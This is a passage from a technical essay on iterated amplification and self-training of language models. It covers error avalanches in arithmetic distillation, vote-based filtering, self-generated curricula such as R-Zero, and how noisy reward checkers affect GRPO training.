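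The method relies on a trained model being able to solve problems slightly harder than its training examples, not on copies of the model dividing a problem between them. It therefore tests repeated distillation, and what happens to errors from round to round, better than it tests decomposition. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Zhang and Parkes that is closer to amplification. In each round, a model worked out sums step by step and then learned to give the answers directly. It went from 6-digit to 24-digit addition.

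Each round used the same number of training steps, which fits the third version of the claim, that the amount of training per round is constant. For addition with the last digit first, the initial training took 10,000 steps, and each round added 15% of that. Going from 16 to 100 digits took 84 rounds, or 126,000 more steps, which brought the total to 13.6 times the initial training. For mazes, going from 9 to 30 moves took 21 rounds, each adding 20% of the initial training, which brought the total to 5.2 times the initial training.

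These multiples don't measure overhead, because the initial training covered only easy problems. The right baseline would be a model trained on correct answers for every length up to 100 digits, which would also need more than 10,000 steps. Each step also takes more computation as the problems get longer, since a 100-digit sum and its answer fill about six times as much text as a 16-digit one. The computation per step would grow in the same way under supervised learning.

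### How filtering stopped the errors

The model learned to copy strings and to add with the last digit first without any filtering of its training answers. On the harder tasks, unfiltered training failed. Accuracy on addition with the first digit first began to fall after a few rounds, and after seven rounds of multiplication the model got only 13.7% of six-digit problems right. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*. Wrong answers at one length make the model worse at the next, so its next set of training answers contains more mistakes.

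They tried two filters, neither of which needs to know the correct answers. The first discards answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. This works because the model usually errs by leaving something out, such as a digit or a whole multiplication step. For addition, a limit of two digits on the difference in length was enough to keep training stable for 60 rounds.

The second filter uses several models trained from different random starting points and keeps an answer only if most of them agree. When four of five models had to agree, the accuracy of the training answers for five-digit by six-digit multiplication rose from an average of 31% to 93.3%. Most individual answers were wrong, so this gain depended on discarding the questions on which too few models agreed.

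Discarding questions takes extra computation. If the average model is right 31% of the time, at least four of the five can be right on at most 39% of the questions. Since 93.3% of the kept answers were right, the filter must have discarded at least 58% of all questions. Each kept example therefore took at least 12 attempts, and the method required training five models instead of one. Both are constant multiples, but together they are considerably larger than the increase from 11 to 31 calls for a vote of three in the earlier example. The discarded questions are also likely to be the harder ones, from which the model has the most to learn.

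In the mazes, an answer passed only if all three models agreed on it. As the number of points increased, over 99.7% of the answers that passed were right. Lee and colleagues compared this vote with a program that checked whether each move was legal and whether the path ended in the right place. Checking the moves helped much more than checking the destination, but the vote did about as well as both checks together. This is encouraging for tasks that have a single right answer but no program to check it.

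To test the model's tolerance for errors, Lee and colleagues added wrong answers to its addition training in either round 5 or round 20, then measured accuracy five rounds later. The model tolerated mistakes up to a threshold, above which it failed abruptly. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits and digits off by one near the end, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This agrees with the evidence from photographs that a student averages out random errors much more easily than systematic ones.

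The threshold was higher in round 20 than in round 5. By then the model had learned more about addition and could apparently treat the wrong answers as exceptions. But it still memorised them, and its accuracy on 19-digit sums that it had once got wrong and then trained on fell further in later rounds. Lee and colleagues kept old answers, whereas the 2018 experiments regularly replaced them. Keeping old answers requires fewer calls, but the mistakes stay in the training data.

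Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to ten digits and had each produce between 10,000 and a million answers to 11-digit sums. For models that were less than 98% accurate on the 11-digit sums, training on a larger set of answers gave worse results, even with the same total amount of training. A small set repeats the same few mistakes, while a large one contains many different mistakes, which seem to do more harm.

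### Taking larger steps

With more rounds, the model could handle inputs further beyond the lengths it had trained on. On copying and last-digit-first addition, the number of extra digits or characters it could handle with over 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Lee and colleagues therefore let it train on all the new lengths it could already handle, instead of just the next one. With this change, multiplication took 19 rounds instead of 41 to get from five-digit to ten-digit numbers.

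If this continued, a task that seems to require removing one step at a time would need only a logarithmic number of rounds, as if the overseer could halve it. A model that lengthens its sums by 10% each round gets from 16 to 100 digits in 20 rounds and to 1,000 digits in 44. Lengthening them by one digit each round would take 84 and 984 rounds.

However, Lee and colleagues chose the larger steps by testing the model against correct answers. They say a practical version would need some other signal of how far the model can safely go. Agreement between several models might work, though it would fail when the models make the same mistake. All of these tasks also have an exact measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits, but nobody can say how much harder one question about public transit is than another.

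Lee and colleagues also repeated the last-digit-first addition experiment with pretrained Llama models of about 1 billion and 3 billion weights, and the larger model extended its range further in each round. This suggests that a developer who starts from a strong language model may need fewer rounds, though each round takes more computation.

In multiplication, the model also had to write out the intermediate sums. Without them it couldn't generalise even slightly, so the loop never started. The rounds enabled it to do longer calculations, but the finished model still reasons at length, as with school mathematics, and can't do a long calculation in one pass.

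### Where the gains level off

A program can easily generate an endless supply of harder arithmetic problems, but in other domains the supply of questions may be limited. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to answer geospatial questions without labelled answers. Over six rounds with the same questions, its accuracy on new ones rose from 63.2% to 71.3%, but was levelling off by the sixth round. When the researchers doubled the accumulated data with each version of the model, accuracy kept rising. *RemoteZero* attributes the plateau mostly to the fixed set of questions, not to a limit of the method.

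That is good for what the loop can achieve but less good for its cost. If the first of six rounds uses 1,000 questions and each later round uses twice as many as the last, the sixth uses 32,000. Each question still takes the same number of calls, so the work per round grows 32-fold. The total is only about twice the last round's work, so the overhead factor could stay constant if ordinary training on the same task also needed that much data. *RemoteZero* doesn't settle this, because doubling was a convenient schedule and a smaller increase might have been enough.

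Some systems make up their own questions. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a language model, the Challenger, earns rewards for inventing problems at the edge of what a second copy, the Solver, can do. The Solver earns rewards for solving them. Starting without any questions or answers from people, the system raised a 4-billion-weight model's score by 6.5 points on mathematics tests and by 7.5 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-weight model gained 3.8 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

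Higher test scores don't show that the training answers stayed accurate. The Challenger looks for problems that are hard for the Solver, and the Solver's own answers are least reliable on those problems. As the problems get harder, the share of wrong training answers could rise while the test score is still going up, because the model still benefits from the right answers. A few more rounds might then cause an avalanche of errors like the one in addition.

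This decline doesn't always happen. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model has correct answers to some of its questions and labels selected others itself. Over three rounds, its labels became more accurate even as the selected questions became harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few examples written by people, and selects problems of medium difficulty from both the human-written and the generated ones.

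*MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to models that work with images, again without outside data. After three rounds, an 8-billion-weight model's score on visual mathematics had risen from 50.7% to 54.1%. Average accuracy was still rising after two more rounds.

Three to six rounds can't show whether errors would stay under control over twenty levels. In the example from the discussion of errors, which had ten subquestions per question and no vote, errors looked harmless for three rounds before the process collapsed. Benchmark scores also don't show whether a round let the model solve problems at a new level of difficulty or only made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic tasks are less realistic, but they can distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

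Deep Cogito says it trains its language models by iterated distillation and amplification. The company's account shows that a developer considers the method practical, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Calculating the overhead factor would require more than the models' total price. It would require the number of rounds, the computation used in each round to generate answers and to train, and the result of giving the same starting model an equal amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. The form of amplification also matters, because letting one model think for longer is a much weaker test of the original idea than having copies of it answer subquestions.

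### When the checker makes mistakes

Many of these systems learn by reinforcement, with a checker that scores the model's answers. The checker may be a program, another model or a vote. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether such mistakes only slow training or change its final result.

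They analysed GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to a question, and the checker scores each one 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers that scored above average more likely.

Let J be the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, one that guesses has J = 0, and one that prefers wrong answers has a negative J. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in the simplest case

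rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the checker is. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse until every answer is wrong. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial mistakes to the checker while a model of 3 billion weights learned to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

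This would be very convenient for iterated amplification, because a faulty overseer would only have to do better than chance, and more training would make up for its errors. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a checker at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one, which would be a constant factor.

The estimate leaves out the effect of the checker's mistakes on σ. The table gives the number of steps relative to a perfect checker when σ is included, calculated from their equation. All three checkers have J = 0.5, and the model starts with half its answers wrong.

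| Checker | Until 10% are wrong | Until 1% are wrong | Until 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of the wrong answers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and rejects a quarter of the right ones | 2.4 | 4.9 | 14 |
| Rejects half of the right answers | 2.4 | 5.5 | 16 |

Late in training, nearly all answers are right. A checker that never rejects right answers therefore gives almost everything a 1, and the model learns a great deal from the occasional 0. If the checker also rejects right answers at random, 0s are common and the model learns little from each one.

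For a checker that rejects right answers, the factor depends on how accurate the model has to become, and in the long run it grows in proportion to 1/√p. If each extra level of a question tree halves the error the model is allowed at the bottom, each level multiplies the factor by about 1.4, and twenty levels would multiply it by about 1,000. A vote or another safeguard that limits the accuracy needed would prevent this growth.

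In the equation, p stays at 1 if the model never answers a question correctly, because there is no right answer to reinforce. In amplification, an overseer that can solve a harder problem therefore has to let the model imitate the overseer's solution or start the model on problems it occasionally gets right. Progress is fastest when about half the answers are right, which is a reason to choose problems near the edge of the model's ability, even though the model's own labels are less reliable on them.

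Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more computation makes up for a faulty checker. They trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems and flipped some of the checker's verdicts at random, so that it accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. They varied the rate of each kind of mistake from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points and had the models write 8, 16 or 32 answers per question, for a total of 108 training runs per model.

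More answers helped at every level of noise, but the gap between good and bad checkers remained. According to the formula that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the larger model's results, each doubling of the number of answers adds only about 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. When both of the checker's error rates are 40%, accuracy under the same formula is about 18 points lower than with a perfect checker. Closing that gap would take slightly more than five doublings, or roughly 36 times as many answers. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that improving the checker is more effective than adding computation.

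Mitsuhashi and colleagues' results don't refute Rad and colleagues' theory that a noisy checker requires more training steps. They varied the number of answers per question, not the number of steps, and every run went through the questions once. Extra answers reduce the random error in each step but don't replace further steps. However, they observed that rewards stopped improving well before the end of each run, which suggests that training for longer on the same questions might not have helped much. They also noted that noisy runs took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, but didn't explore this trade-off.

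In a smaller set of runs with equal rates of both mistakes, more computation did sometimes make up for the noise. With 64 answers per question and 30% of verdicts wrong, the larger model did better than it had with four answers and a perfect checker. It used 16 times as many answers, whereas dividing by J = 0.4 would predict 2.5 times as many steps. But four answers is a very low starting point, and a developer who already uses 64 would gain much less from adding more.

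Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that false negatives do more harm than false positives, as one would expect from the table above. Their fitted formulas only weakly support this. For the smaller model, a 50% rate of false positives alone lowers the predicted accuracy by 14 points, while the same rate of false negatives alone lowers it by 10. For the larger model, the formula predicts that a moderate rate of either mistake alone improves accuracy by about 8 points. An improvement that large from wrong verdicts may well be due to chance, since each combination had only one run.

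A developer who knows how often the checker is wrong can correct for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive an adjusted reward that is correct on average, much as Christiano combines easily obtained scores with occasional ones that take more work. Their second correction needs only the rate of false negatives, which they estimate during training by rechecking some rejected answers. In iterated amplification, estimating these error rates requires consulting something more reliable than the usual overseer, which adds calls to every round.

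All of this work assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. But a language model that judges answers is more likely to be wrong about the same kinds of question every time, which can make an average J misleading. Suppose a checker always judges correctly on three quarters of the questions and always incorrectly on the rest. On average it accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.5, the same as for the checker in the middle row of the table. Random mistakes at those rates would only slow the model's learning. With this checker, the model learns three quarters of the questions quickly and gets steadily worse on the others. More training makes it give those wrong answers more consistently, and the overseer in the next round relies on them.
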